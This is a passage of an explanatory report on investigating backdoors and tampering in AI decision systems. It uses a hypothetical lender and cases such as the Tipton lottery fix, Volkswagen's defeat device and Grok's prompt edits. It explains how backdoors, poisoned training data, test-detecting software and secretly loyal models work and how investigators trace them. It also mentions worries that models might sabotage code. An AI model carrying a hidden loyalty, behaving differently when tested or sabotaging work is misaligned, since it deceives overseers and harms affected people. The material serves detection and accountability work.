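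Re-scoring everyone matters because the favoured broker's customers may not be the only people affected. Suppose somebody also raised a competing broker's default rate in the table from 5% to 15%, and nine good applicants were refused as a result. A search that started from suspicious approvals would miss them. The applicants don't know anything went wrong, and the lender has no repayment record that could reveal the mistake.

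The lender should tell these nine people that its decision was wrong, offer each a loan on the original terms and correct any record of the refusal. It should also pay for their losses. If one of them borrowed $10,000 elsewhere for three years at 14% instead of the lender's 8%, they paid $341.78 a month instead of $313.36, or about $1,020 more in total. Some losses, such as a missed house purchase, are harder to calculate. Wells Fargo gave each affected customer a single point of contact and offered free mediation.

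The lender should honour its contracts with the 12 people who got loans by mistake, and not demand early repayment, unless there is evidence that they took part in the scheme. It should check whether they can afford the payments and offer easier terms to those who can't. If the lender sets interest rates by score, re-scoring will also identify borrowers who paid too much interest, and the lender should refund the excess.

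A 2022 error at the credit bureau Equifax shows how long compensation can take when several companies are involved. For about three weeks, some of its scoring models used a fixed date instead of the current one. More than 600,000 people had scores at least 10 points too low, according to National Mortgage News. Its article *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores* reports that Equifax notified lenders and insurers by that summer and offered to reimburse lenders that adjusted their interest rates. The refunds depended on those companies acting, and Pennsylvania's attorney general later had to urge more of them to do so. In August 2026 a federal court gave preliminary approval to a $100 million settlement, according to Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026). Kiplinger reports that the settlement could cover about 4 million people,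 that Equifax denies wrongdoing and that the final hearing is due on 22 January 2027, nearly five years after the error.

The lender made its own decisions and knows its applicants, so it can contact and repay them directly, as Two Sigma did with its clients. Letters to applicants will make the inquiry public, so the lender should secure the evidence and close the insider's access before sending them. It shouldn't wait until it has identified the insider. The law may also set a deadline for telling customers or regulators.

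## Tracing a backdoor to a change and to a person

Before the lender dismisses somebody, sues them or goes to the police, it needs a chain of evidence showing which change caused the behaviour, which account was used to make the change, who was using the account and what that person intended.

If investigators are 90% sure of each of the four links, assuming the earlier ones hold, they can be only about 66% (0.9⁴) sure of the whole chain. That might be enough for a civil court in many countries, where a claim need only be more likely true than not, but it would be far too low for a criminal conviction.

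| Link | Evidence for it | How it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour to change | Undoing the change removes the behaviour, and redoing it brings the behaviour back | Two changes work together, or nobody kept the old versions |
| Change to account | Version histories, database logs, tickets | Somebody edited the log |
| Account to person | Door records, cameras, the device used | A shared account, a stolen password or deliberate framing |
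| Person to intent | Concealment, benefit, repeated edits, false statements | A mistake, or an honest belief that the change was right |

### Finding the change

Suppose the lender has a full backup from last year in which the broker's code makes no difference to the score. Investigators can install it on a test machine and replace its parts with the current ones, one at a time, running the paired test after each replacement. If the 80 points appear with the current broker table and disappear when the old table is restored, the table is the cause. If no single part makes the points appear, the effect may require two parts, such as a new line of code that reads a new column in the table. Investigators can then start from the current system and put old parts into it one at a time, because replacing either of the two will make the points disappear.

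Investigators next need to find out when the part changed. For the broker table, they can read the broker's figure in each backup. A change to the code may be hard to spot among thousands of harmless lines, so they can use bisection, a common debugging method. If there are 1,000 saved versions since the last clean one, they test version 500. If the favour is present, it arrived in version 500 or earlier, and otherwise later. Each test halves the number of candidates, so ten tests are enough.

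Bisection is reliable only if the favour was added once and never removed. If an insider removes it before every audit and restores it afterwards, the search may find only one of several changes. But testing a scoring system takes little compute, so the lender could run the paired test on all 40 applications in all 1,000 versions. Those 80,000 runs would give a complete history of when the favour was on and off.

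For a language model, investigators can bisect the checkpoints saved during training. With 64 checkpoints, six tests will show roughly when the model learned the behaviour, and therefore which batch of training examples to read. The answer is less exact than for code because a model may pick up a behaviour gradually. Its replies also vary, so a test can be wrong. If each test is right 95% of the time, all six will be right only 74% of the time. Running each test three times and taking the majority result raises this to 96%.

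### Tracing a bad output to training examples

Poisoned examples are harder to isolate than a line of code, because a backdoor usually depends on a group of them. Investigators can't test every possible group by removing it and retraining the model, since even 100 examples form more than 10³⁰ groups.

*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that discards clean training examples until only the poisoned ones remain. It starts from one error that the backdoor caused. For each training example, it estimates how forgetting that example would change the model's weights, and sorts the examples into two groups by the similarity of these changes. It then makes a copy of the model forget one group by training the copy to treat all answers as equally likely for those examples, while keeping its other answers the same.

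If x is the case that went wrong and y is the wrong answer, the forgotten group counts as innocent when

loss of the copy on (x, y) ≤ loss of the original on (x, y).

Suppose the original model is confident in the wrong answer, so its loss on that answer is only 0.1. If the loss stays at 0.1 after the model forgets group A, the backdoor didn't depend on group A, and the method discards that group. If the loss rises to 2.5 after the model forgets group B, group B contains poisoned examples, and the method splits it again.

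Shan and colleagues tested this on six types of attack against image and malware classifiers. In every test, at least 98.4% of the examples the method flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned ones. They emphasise the first figure because a wrongly flagged example can lead to a false accusation. In one test, about 5,000 of 50,000 images were poisoned, and 99.5% of the flagged images were poisoned. The other flagged images, about 25, were innocent, and the people who supplied them could be falsely accused.

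An older technique, influence functions, uses calculus to estimate how much each training example contributed to an answer. In Shan and colleagues' tests it did much worse, and on a large set of images it had not finished after 15 days. *Delta-Influence* (2024) later used influence functions to build a more successful method that can start from a single bad output.

In all these experiments, the investigator had a complete and accurate copy of the training data. Shan and colleagues also assumed that the attacker could alter only the data. An insider may be able to swap the dataset after training or edit the weights directly, and tracing would then attribute the backdoor to unrelated examples.

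### Backdoored code completions

Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, studied models that suggest the next lines of a program. They fine-tuned models on 80,000 ordinary files and 20 planted ones, which taught the model to suggest insecure code when a certain comment appeared. One of the attacks used 140 planted files. Their method, CodeTracer, starts from a bad suggestion that a user has reported and works in three steps:

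- A language model describes what is unsafe about the suggestion, including ways in which somebody might disguise the same logic.
- A search program compares the unsafe lines with every function in the training files and keeps the 500 files that contain the closest matches.
- The language model reads each of these files and judges whether it contains the same unsafe logic.

Gao and colleagues compared CodeTracer with ten earlier methods, including the one from 2022:

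| | Shan and colleagues' method | CodeTracer |
|---|---|---|
| Planted files missed | 17% to 89% | 0% to 3% |
| Clean files wrongly flagged, out of 80,000 | 68 to 330 | 25 to 72 |

The older method did badly because the planted code resembled ordinary code and did not form a separate group. There were also far fewer planted examples than in the method's own tests.

Gao and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of 0.00 for CodeTracer, which is correct to two decimal places but misleading as a basis for accusing someone. There were 20 planted files and 25 to 72 false alarms, so only 22% to 44% of the flagged files were planted. An employer who disciplined whoever wrote each flagged file would mostly punish innocent people.

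When Gao and colleagues removed the flagged files from the training data, the backdoors worked at most 3% of the time, compared with up to 89% before. This shows that the list contained the cause, but some files on it may have been harmless. The lender should use such a list to choose which files to read, and count the flagged files for each contributor. Suppose nine engineers supplied equal shares of the data, one of them planted 20 files, and the 45 false alarms are spread evenly. The guilty engineer would have 25 flagged files and the others five each. But a careless engineer might have far more than five.

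CodeTracer also relies on honest reports. Someone who wanted to frame a colleague could make up a bad suggestion that resembled the colleague's code and report it. Gao and colleagues recommend that a person review each report. The lender should also try to reproduce the output on its preserved copy of the model before tracing it.

When several organisations train a model together without pooling their data, investigators may need to know which participant poisoned it. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) developed a method for this in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*. According to Gao and colleagues, such methods typically need records of the updates made during training, so they are of little use to an organisation that did not keep those records.

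### From a change to an account and a person

The lender's broker table doesn't record who edits it. But suppose the logging that the lender quietly added during its inquiry records the next edit. On the evening after the quarterly recalculation, a modeller's account changes the broker's figure from 8% to 1%. The lender now knows which account made the change, but someone else may have known the password or found the modeller's computer unlocked.

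Version histories can mislead in the same way, because in Git, the most widely used version-control program, the author's name on a change is text that anyone can type. The lender should rely instead on the login used to upload the change.

A Taiwanese criminal case shows how several of these weaknesses can combine. An engineer who had managed a company's server left in February 2020 and joined a new firm. Two months later, the server's log showed a login by an account called "test" from the new firm's internet address. Prosecutors charged the engineer with breaking into the server, and the court acquitted in December 2025. Taoyuan District Court's *臺灣桃園地方法院刑事判決*, the judgment, gives these reasons:

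- **The log:** It was an ordinary text file that an administrator could edit, and the company making the complaint controlled it.
- **The account:** The engineer used to create accounts for colleagues, and the company could not rule out that somebody else used "test".
- **The address:** Everyone at the new firm shared it, including five other former employees of the company.

The company had tried to defend the log by citing an explanation from Google's AI model Gemini that any edit would leave a permanent trace, which a certain command could find. The court refused to rely on this explanation because the company gave no source for it. The court also noticed that the command had shown nothing even after a new login had changed the log, so an empty result could not prove that nobody had edited the file.

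The lender can avoid this outcome by combining records that different people control. The building's door records, the modeller's laptop and the database log might all show that the modeller was at the keyboard that evening, and nobody at the lender could easily falsify all three. Investigators should look just as hard for records that clear the modeller, such as a record of a video call the modeller made from another city at the same time. They should also check who else was in the building, because someone with a stolen password could have chosen an evening when the modeller was working late.

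OpenAI's security team combined logs with camera footage after finding a recording device in an executive conference room on 30 September 2026. In October, prosecutors charged one of the company's engineers with illegally intercepting conversations. The Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* describes the evidence in the complaint. The engineer had allegedly asked a workplace tool which rooms the company's leaders used, and a chatbot account associated with his wife contained questions about building a hidden recorder. No camera covered the room when somebody installed the device, but other cameras showed the engineer nearby. A camera the company added later allegedly recorded him checking behind the television where the device had been.

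Each item could have an innocent explanation, and someone else may have typed the questions into the chatbot account. The prosecution's case is that the items all point to one person. The allegations, which the engineer's lawyer disputes, are unproven and concern eavesdropping, not tampering with a model.

### Recognising an author by coding style

If the logs are missing, investigators may try to identify the author from the code itself. Programmers differ in how they name variables, arrange loops, write comments and handle errors. In code-style analysis, investigators measure these habits in files whose authors are known, then check whose habits best match the suspicious code. This cannot help with the broker table, because a changed number shows none of these habits. It also works poorly on a few lines of code, or where a team uses a program that formats everyone's code the same way.

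Even a good test gives weak evidence when there are many possible authors. Suppose it matches the true author 90% of the time and wrongly matches any other person 5% of the time. With n equally likely authors, the chance that a matched person wrote the code is

0.90 / (0.90 + (n − 1) × 0.05).

For the lender's fifty insiders, this is 0.90 / (0.90 + 2.45) = 27%. Testing all fifty would produce about 3.35 matches on average, and at most one of those people wrote the code. Other evidence can make the test far more useful by reducing the number of candidates:

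| Possible authors | Chance that a matched person is the author |
|---|---|
| 50, everyone with access to some part of the system | 27% |
| 36, those who can edit the broker table | 34% |
| 12, the developers | 62% |
| 3, the system administrators | 90% |

The lender should test everyone, not just its main suspect, because otherwise it won't learn how many colleagues would also match. If it tests all fifty people and exactly one matches, the chance that this person is the author rises to 78%, because the other 49 did not match. Exactly one match would occur only about 9% of the time.

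Code can also match a person's style because someone else copied that person's old code or imitated them on purpose, so an accusation should never rest on style alone.

### When AI agents write the code

Coding style is much less useful for identifying who made a change when people no longer write the code themselves. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude writes over 80% of the company's internal code, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. Banerjee and Aarne cite a report by Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, that AI wrote all the code he contributed in December 2025.

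If all fifty of the lender's insiders use the same agent, the suspicious code may match everyone equally well. If the test has a 50% chance of matching the author and the same chance of matching anyone else, a matched person is 2% likely to be the author, the same as before the test. The analysis may identify which model wrote the code, but not who asked for it.

If an AI agent wrote the change, the best evidence is the record of its session, which shows who started it, what instructions it received, which files it read and who approved the result. This can be better evidence than the code alone, which is all that a manual edit leaves, because a person who told the agent to favour a broker may have left that request in plain words. The lender has to keep these records and make sure that agents don't all work through one shared account.

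Agents also create new innocent explanations. A modeller may have approved 2,000 lines without reading them, or the agent may have followed an instruction that an outsider had hidden in a document. An agent could also make a harmful change that nobody requested, in which case the chain might lead to an account and a session but to no guilty person. Transformer reports that some safety researchers worry that a model used inside an AI company might sabotage the company's code or experiments.

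### Accident, honest belief or deception

Suppose the records show that the modeller changed the broker's figure to 1%. There are at least three explanations. The modeller may have typed in the wrong row, believed that the broker's recorded defaults were errors, or helped the broker for money.

Investigators should ask how well each explanation accounts for what they find:

| Finding | Possible innocent explanation | Evidence that would help to decide |
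|---|---|---|
| Repeated edits | The modeller kept correcting what looked like the same error | Whether the modeller reported the error or corrected its source |
| Concealment | Nobody required staff to announce such edits | Whether the modeller deleted records or announced other edits |
| Benefit | The broker is a friend who repaid a loan | Whether the payments follow the edits or the approved loans |
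| False statements | The modeller was afraid of losing the job over a mistake | Whether the statement came before or after an accusation, and what it hid |

Repetition is the best evidence against an accident. If the modeller changed the figure after each of four recalculations, and the changes were slips that landed at random among 2,000 rows, the chance of the last three hitting the same row as the first would be one in eight billion. Repetition doesn't show bad intent, though, because an honest person who thought the figure was wrong would also have changed it each time.

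To separate honest belief from deception, investigators can ask what else an honest person would have done. Someone who thought the defaults were errors could have asked a colleague to correct the repayment records, and the next recalculation would then have given the right figure. Repeatedly changing only the table suggests that the modeller didn't want anyone to check the records.

Evidence of a benefit is useful mainly when the benefit's timing matches the tampering. A payment from the broker three days after each approval is much stronger evidence than a holiday the two families took together. The lack of a payment doesn't clear the modeller, since people also tamper out of loyalty or resentment. People lie for many reasons, so a false statement is strongest as evidence when it concerns something only a guilty person would need to hide. Investigators should ask for the modeller's account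 before they reveal what the logs contain. Prosecutors combine the same kinds of evidence in their unproven case against Jian Wu, the former Two Sigma modeller.

### Eddie Tipton's lottery software

Eddie Tipton was the security director of the Multi-State Lottery Association, which built the computers that drew winning numbers for several US states. Investigators had evidence about him before they found the change.

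An Iowa jury convicted Tipton in 2015 over a $16.5 million jackpot from December 2010. Prosecutors alleged he had installed a hidden program from a USB drive. According to *How lottery insider allegedly fixed jackpots* (2015), they also alleged he had set the security cameras to record only one second per minute. Press Herald reports that prosecutors could not produce the program because the computers had since been erased or destroyed. The jury also saw a blurred video of a man buying the winning ticket, whom some witnesses identified as Tipton. His lawyer told reporters there was "absolutely no evidence" that he had altered the computers, according to ABA Journal.

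An appeals court nevertheless held that a jury could reasonably infer tampering. According to Courthouse News Service, the court reasoned in part that the numbers on the ticket were chosen by hand and that there were two sets of them, which made sense if either of two computers might run the draw. The inference is reasonable, but it does not link the behaviour to a particular change.

The missing link turned up in Wisconsin, where the lottery had retired three of the association's computers in 2013 and locked them away. Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2016) describes what consultants found on them. One file in the number generator differed from the version that the association had submitted for outside checking. The altered file produced predictable numbers if three conditions held:

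- the date was the 147th, 327th or 363rd day of the year;
- the draw took place after 8 p.m.;
- the day was a Wednesday or a Saturday.

The consultants checked every Megabucks draw made on these computers and found four that met the conditions, on 29 December 2007, 22 November 2008, 27 May 2009 and 29 December 2010. When they recreated the circumstances of those draws on the original computers, they got exactly the numbers that the lottery had drawn. A Megabucks draw picks six numbers from 49, so the chance of reproducing even one draw by luck is about one in 14 million. The matches are therefore unusually strong evidence that the change caused those results.

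The file alone was not enough to identify its author. Tipton had built the software, sometimes had remote access to the computers and had helped to update them in late 2007, but a colleague had also helped to deliver the machines. One of the consultants said that even someone with the source code could not have predicted the numbers without knowing how the program used several other facts, such as the computer's name. This narrowed the suspects to people who understood the design in detail.

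The strongest evidence that Tipton was responsible came from his friend Robert Rhodes, who had claimed the $2 million jackpot of 29 December 2007. Rhodes told investigators that Tipton had given him cards with sets of numbers to play in that draw and agreed to split the money. Rhodes said he got more cards before the draw of 29 December 2010 but lost his nerve and played only some of the numbers. He later found the winning combination among those he had left out.

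Rhodes was facing charges, so he had a reason to blame somebody else. However, he gave his statement in December 2015, a month before the consultants submitted their summary, and both dates he named are among the four that the code selected. His statement and the code therefore support each other as independent evidence.

Rhodes also said that, according to Tipton, the altered file had the same size and checksum as the approved one. A checksum is a short number that programs use to detect accidental damage to a file, and a simple one is easy to match on purpose, unlike a SHA-256 hash. If Rhodes was right, a routine check would have passed the altered file, and only a comparison of the contents would have exposed it.

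Tipton pleaded guilty in Iowa to ongoing criminal conduct, and in August 2017 a judge sentenced him to up to 25 years in prison, according to The Gazette. The Iowa Supreme Court had thrown out his first conviction that June, partly because the state had brought the tampering charge too late. Justia's *State v. Tipton* (2017) explains that the normal limit was three years, and that prosecutors could not use the extra year allowed for fraud because they had not shown that they investigated diligently. The ruling made little practical difference, since prosecutors had already agreed to give up that conviction as part of the plea deal, as Fox Business' *Court says Iowa lottery rigging investigation took too long* reports. But it shows the risk an organisation takes when it delays its inquiry to gather better evidence.

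### ByteDance's intern

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, said in October 2024 that an intern had maliciously interfered with the training of an AI model that summer. The company added that the interference had not affected its online services and that rumours of losses involving more than 8,000 processors were exaggerated, according to TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024). Chen reports in the South China Morning Post that the company dismissed the intern in August.

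In November ByteDance sued the former intern in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. Suing an intern is unusual in China, especially for so much, according to The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024). Wang and Jin report in *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m* that the company also accused the intern of altering code and demanded a public apology. No ruling appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

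In the terms used for the lender, this would be sabotage, not a backdoor, because the alleged aim was to disrupt training. ByteDance has said publicly that training went wrong and that an intern acted maliciously. It hasn't publicly explained how it connected the altered code to an account, or how it ruled out other people who might have used that account. ByteDance may have excellent evidence on both points, but outsiders can't judge the accusation without seeing it.

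### Which laws have been used

Prosecutors have mostly relied on laws that are older than modern AI. Wisconsin charged Tipton with three kinds of offence:

| Charge | What prosecutors had to show | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Racketeering | A pattern of theft by fraud and computer crime | 15 years |
| Theft by fraud | He obtained the state's money by deception | 10 years |
| Computer crime (four counts) | He knowingly modified data without authorisation, intending to defraud or obtain property | 3½ years per count |

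The fraud charges carried longer sentences than the computer charges. They also suit a case like the lender's, because they depend on deception and gain rather than on how the insider got into the system. If the modeller took money from the broker and hid it from the lender, prosecutors could call that fraud even though the modeller was allowed to log in.

Other laws cover different conduct. Trade-secret law applies to taking information, not to altering a system. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft* concerns thousands of pages that Linwei Ding copied, and nobody accused him of changing a model. Prosecutors in the OpenAI case used a law against secret recording, and ByteDance chose a civil claim for damages.

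The outcome is much less certain when an employee misuses access that the employer granted. Wisconsin's computer-crime charge requires a modification "without authorization". The lender never wrote down which edits to the broker table were allowed, so a defence lawyer could argue that the modeller was authorised to make any of them. Prosecutors could reply that permission to correct a figure doesn't cover falsifying it, much as the Wisconsin complaint stated that the lottery never allowed anyone to alter its winning numbers. None of the cases described here produced a court ruling on that argument for an AI decision system.

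The argument matters most when the insider gained nothing. If the modeller had favoured the broker out of friendship, or had refused good applicants to damage the lender, fraud would be harder to prove, and the case might depend entirely on what "authorised" means.

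## Judging a system when its supplier or leadership is under suspicion

The lender's inquiry has so far relied on people who want to know the truth. Suppose instead that the chief executive secretly owns a third of the favoured broker. He or she also appoints the head of internal audit, chooses the outside expert and can dismiss anyone who asks for more files. The paired tests and log searches would work as well as before, but the results would go to the chief executive, who has the strongest reason to hide them.

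Suppliers cause a similar problem. If the lender rents its payslip reader from another company, that company holds the weights, training data and logs, and the lender sees only the incomes the model returns. The lender can ask the supplier to investigate, but a supplier that had tampered with its own model would report finding nothing, just as an honest one would.

### What an outside examiner should demand

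An outside examiner may come from a regulator, a court or the independent members of the board. Whoever appoints the examiner should also pay the fees and receive the report. The examiner needs four things that the suspect can't prepare in advance:

| Demand | At the lender | How a suspect might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Weights, code, broker table and prompt, which the examiner's own staff copy from the live servers | Running part of the system somewhere else |
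| Records | Logs and backups, plus matching records from the credit bureau, the brokers and the bank that pays out the loans | Deleting the lender's own copies |
| Independent test conditions | Cases and dates that the examiner chooses and doesn't announce | Software that recognises a test |
| A reference model | An old copy that somebody outside the firm has kept, or a new model that the examiner trains | Withholding the training data or the training method |

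Prompting alone is rarely enough to judge a system. Lamerton and Roger learned almost nothing from questioning their disloyal models until their questions named the right politician, and they consider monitoring the training data the main defence.

The examiner also has to check that the copy is the system the lender really uses. This can be done with outside records, because the credit bureau has a record of whose files the lender looked up and every applicant has a decision letter. An examiner with the legal power to do so can ask ten of the broker's 40 customers, chosen at random, for their letters and papers, and run their applications through the copy. If the chief executive has supplied a clean copy, it will reject the 12 people who got loans only because of the extra 80 points, and a sample of ten has a 98% chance of including at least one of them. If the copy's decisions don't match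 the letters, the examiner should stop trusting the copy, though the mismatch doesn't identify the culprit.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

For years, Volkswagen passed official emissions tests with software that detected when a car was being tested. In such a test, a car stands on rollers in a laboratory while a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds. When the software detected these conditions, it kept emissions of nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases, within the legal limit. On the road, it let the cars emit much more. The US legal term for such a mechanism is "defeat device". Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars worldwide with this software.

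The lender's backdoor gives the wrong result in only one case out of 5,000, whereas Volkswagen's software worked properly only during tests, which were rare. Anyone who measured a car's emissions on an ordinary road could therefore have exposed the software, but regulators relied mainly on laboratory tests.

In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, commissioned West Virginia University to measure emissions from three diesel cars on US roads with portable equipment. The organisation hoped to show that diesel cars could meet strict American limits. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens passed when California's regulators tested them on rollers.

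The BMW served as a control, because it should also have failed if the portable equipment had been faulty or the routes unusually demanding. Still, the measurements showed only that the two Volkswagens behaved differently on the road, not why, and the researchers did not accuse the company of cheating when they published their results in May 2014.

Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled about 500,000 cars in December 2014 for a software update. California's regulators tested updated cars in 2015 and still found excessive emissions. They and the federal Environmental Protection Agency then refused to approve the next year's diesel models without a proper explanation. In August, an employee defied management's instructions and told the Californian regulators that the cars controlled emissions differently on test rollers and on the road. The company admitted using a defeat device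 in September, 16 months after road tests had first raised questions about its cars' emissions. Volkswagen gave the explanation only when regulators could stop it from selling cars, so an examiner needs some power to penalise a company that stalls.

Contag, Li and colleagues (2017), in *How They Did It*, worked out how the software recognised a test. They analysed the program in the engine's control unit, partly with the help of technical documents that had found their way onto the internet. The relevant function was labelled as if it dealt with engine noise. It tracked how far the car had travelled since the engine started. An official test prescribes the speed at every moment, so the distance at every moment is known in advance. The software stored a lower curve L and an upper curve U for each of several tests, and stayed in test mode as long as

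L(t) ≤ s(t) ≤ U(t),

where s(t) is the distance after t seconds. Suppose a test covers 1,000 metres in the first 195 seconds and the curves allow 950 to 1,050. A commuter who has driven 1,400 metres by then has left the band, and the software switches to road mode. Later versions also used the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers.

Contag and colleagues then wrote a program to search for this kind of check automatically. They ran it on about 900 versions of engine software and found a potential defeat device in more than 400, spanning eight years. They also found a different mechanism, based on the time since the engine started, in a Fiat Chrysler car.

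The code is much better evidence of intent than the road measurements. High emissions could come from a badly tuned engine, but storing the distance curves of several government tests has to be deliberate. The code still doesn't show who ordered it. Bosch supplied the control units, and carmakers could adjust them through stored values, so even the person who wrote a line of code may not have known how a carmaker would use it.

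In October 2015 the head of Volkswagen's American business, Michael Horn, told Congress that a couple of software engineers were to blame. Volkswagen contradicted him when it pleaded guilty in 2017, admitting that supervisors had known about the software and that employees had destroyed documents. It agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. US courts sentenced an engineer, James Liang, to 40 months in prison and a manager, Oliver Schmidt, to seven years. In May 2025 a German court convicted four more former managers and engineers of fraud. US prosecutors charged the former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, in 2018. He denies wrongdoing, and his German trial opened in September 2024 but soon stopped because of his health.

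Prosecutors took years to work upwards from the engineers, but the company's guilt was settled much sooner. An examiner at the lender should expect the same pattern and ask early who approved the work, who received warnings and who told staff to stay silent.

### Grok and its owner's views

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, a company Elon Musk founded and leads. In February 2025, users found that its system prompt, the text a developer puts before every conversation, included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed the instruction, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of the company, said an employee had added it without asking anyone.

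In May, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. Grok's developer, xAI, said that somebody had made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, bypassing the usual review. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, tighten the review and set up a 24-hour monitoring team. It didn't publicly name the person or explain the motive.

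If xAI's account is right, both changes were tampering, but neither was a well-hidden backdoor. The May instruction affected so many conversations that users noticed within hours. The claim that the changes were unauthorised rests on xAI's own statement, and xAI holds the logs that could confirm it. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders read them, but outsiders still can't check that the running system uses the same text. The February instruction would have benefited Musk, which is a reason to ask who wanted it but doesn't prove that he did.

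The third case involved no instruction, as far as anyone outside the company can tell. Soon after Grok 4 was released in July 2025, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. The programmer Simon Willison asked it for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, and its visible work included a search for Musk's posts on the subject. Willison found no instruction in the prompt to do this and thought the behaviour was probably unintended. The model had information that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI, which may have led it to give his opinions special weight. The company gave much the same explanation and changed the prompt.

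As with the insecure code that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for certain groups, the outputs alone could reflect either an accident of training or a deliberate choice. A paired test could help separate the two. An examiner with access to the model could tell it that another company had built it and ask the same questions. If the model then searched for the other company's owner, xAI's explanation would look right. If it still searched for Musk, something in its training probably favoured Musk in particular, though even that would not establish intent.

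### The case for studying secret loyalties

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that researchers should treat secret loyalties as a distinct problem. It cites as evidence that researchers have already trained openly available models to have loyalties that black-box audits miss, and that a widely used model, evidently Grok 4, was found to consult one individual's views. The second case shows that a model can defer to a particular person without telling the user in its answer, but it is weak evidence of the threat itself, because a secret loyalty in the paper's sense is one that somebody instils on purpose.

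The paper argues that secret loyalties need a separate field because public scrutiny and competition may restrain a company that openly builds a biased model, but neither works on a bias that nobody knows about. It proposes five lines of research, including building test models with broader loyalties and measuring whether existing detectors can find them. It also identifies an advantage for defenders. A secret loyalty has a principal, so an examiner can list candidates, whereas a model that has developed bad aims by accident could have almost any aim.

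*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that that list would have about 25 high-priority principals, mostly senior officials of powerful states and heads of AI companies, or 500 to 2,000 names if every technical insider is included. At 1,000 conversations per name, an automated auditor would need 25,000 conversations for the short list and up to two million for the long one. Both are feasible, though the audit would still miss a loyalty that appears only in situations the auditor doesn't test.

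The essay treats company leaders as a main worry because they can access the training systems, bypass security rules and see models without the usual safeguards. They are also likely to be among the last people AI replaces. The essay suggests buying models from several companies and having them check one another, since the same person or group is unlikely to have corrupted them all. A lender could have models from two suppliers read each payslip and then examine the disagreements, provided that the suppliers haven't adapted the same open model. However, the essay also predicts that one AI company will pull ahead of the rest, which would leave no equal to check it against.

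The main objection is that models are not capable enough for the worst version, in which a model schemes for its principal in every situation. In October 2025, *Secretly Loyal AIs* argued that an attacker would gain nothing valuable by corrupting Claude 4 Opus, then a leading model, because the model could not do much with its loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne likewise wrote that current models lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme on an attacker's behalf, but might acquire them soon. The experiments also have a gap. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* points out that subtly favouring somebody is quite different from reasoning strategically about how to advance their interests.

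The gap in the experiments remains, but models have quickly become more capable. The LessWrong essay argues that the danger becomes serious once AI can do AI research by itself, because a disloyal model could then pass its loyalty on to the models it helps to build. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's internal code, so models take part in that work. It is less certain that a model could hide its disloyalty, because a developer can read much of its written reasoning and record everything it does, which no employer can do with a human spy.

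Training a loyalty into a model might also have side effects that reveal it. In one experiment, models trained only to write insecure code became malicious in many other ways. According to the essay, the loyalties that researchers have planted so far have not spread to other behaviour like this.

The debate about whether AI models scheme matters little for most decision systems. A supplier could already build a payslip reader that adds a fifth to some incomes, and the reader would not have to be capable of strategy to do this.

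### Buying a model as a mystery shopper

Volkswagen knew what an official emissions test looked like. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that a supplier can't recognise, because it arrives as an ordinary order. The supplier is a company that trains models on its customers' data, and a consumer protection authority poses as a customer. The authority supplies the data and specifies how to train the model. It also trains its own models in the same way, some clean and some with backdoors, and checks which group the supplier's model resembles.

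The method looks for semantic backdoors, which respond to a kind of content instead of a fixed mark. For example, a network that sorts pictures into ten classes might label every picture of fruit or vegetables as a horse. Training involves chance, so the authority can't simply compare the models' hashes or weights and compares their outputs instead.

For each picture, a network produces one number per class before it settles on an answer. If z₁ and z₂ are the lists of numbers from two networks, the distance between them is

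1 − (z₁ · z₂) / (|z₁| × |z₂|),

where z₁ · z₂ means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and |z| is the square root of the sum of the squares. Suppose there are three classes, horse, car and ship, and the picture shows an apple:

| Model | Horse, car, ship | Distance from clean model A |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model A | 1, 2, 2 | 0 |
| Clean model B | 2, 2, 1 | 0.11 |
| Supplier's model | 6, −2, 3 | 0.62 |

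The two clean models give slightly different class probabilities for a picture of an apple, while the supplier's model gives "horse" a far higher probability. The authority measures the distance between the suspect model's outputs and a clean model's for many pictures, then calculates the standard deviation of those distances. A model with one poisoned class may give similar outputs to a clean model for most pictures and very different outputs for a few, which makes the standard deviation large. The suspect's score is the median of its standard deviations across all the clean models. The authority chooses the cut-off score that best separates its own clean and poisoned models.

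It also has to choose the pictures without knowing what the backdoor responds to. It can use ordinary test pictures, or generate pictures that the suspect model confidently puts in a class even though they look unlike normal members of that class. For a network with the fruit backdoor, the generated "horses" looked like fruit.

Berta and colleagues trained 14 clean and 14 poisoned models on each of two standard image datasets, and judged each model by comparing it with the other 27. The table shows how many of the 28 models each method classified correctly when the models were also trained to withstand small changes to the images. Guessing would get about 14 right.

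| Method | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| Mystery shopping, ordinary pictures | 28 | 28 |
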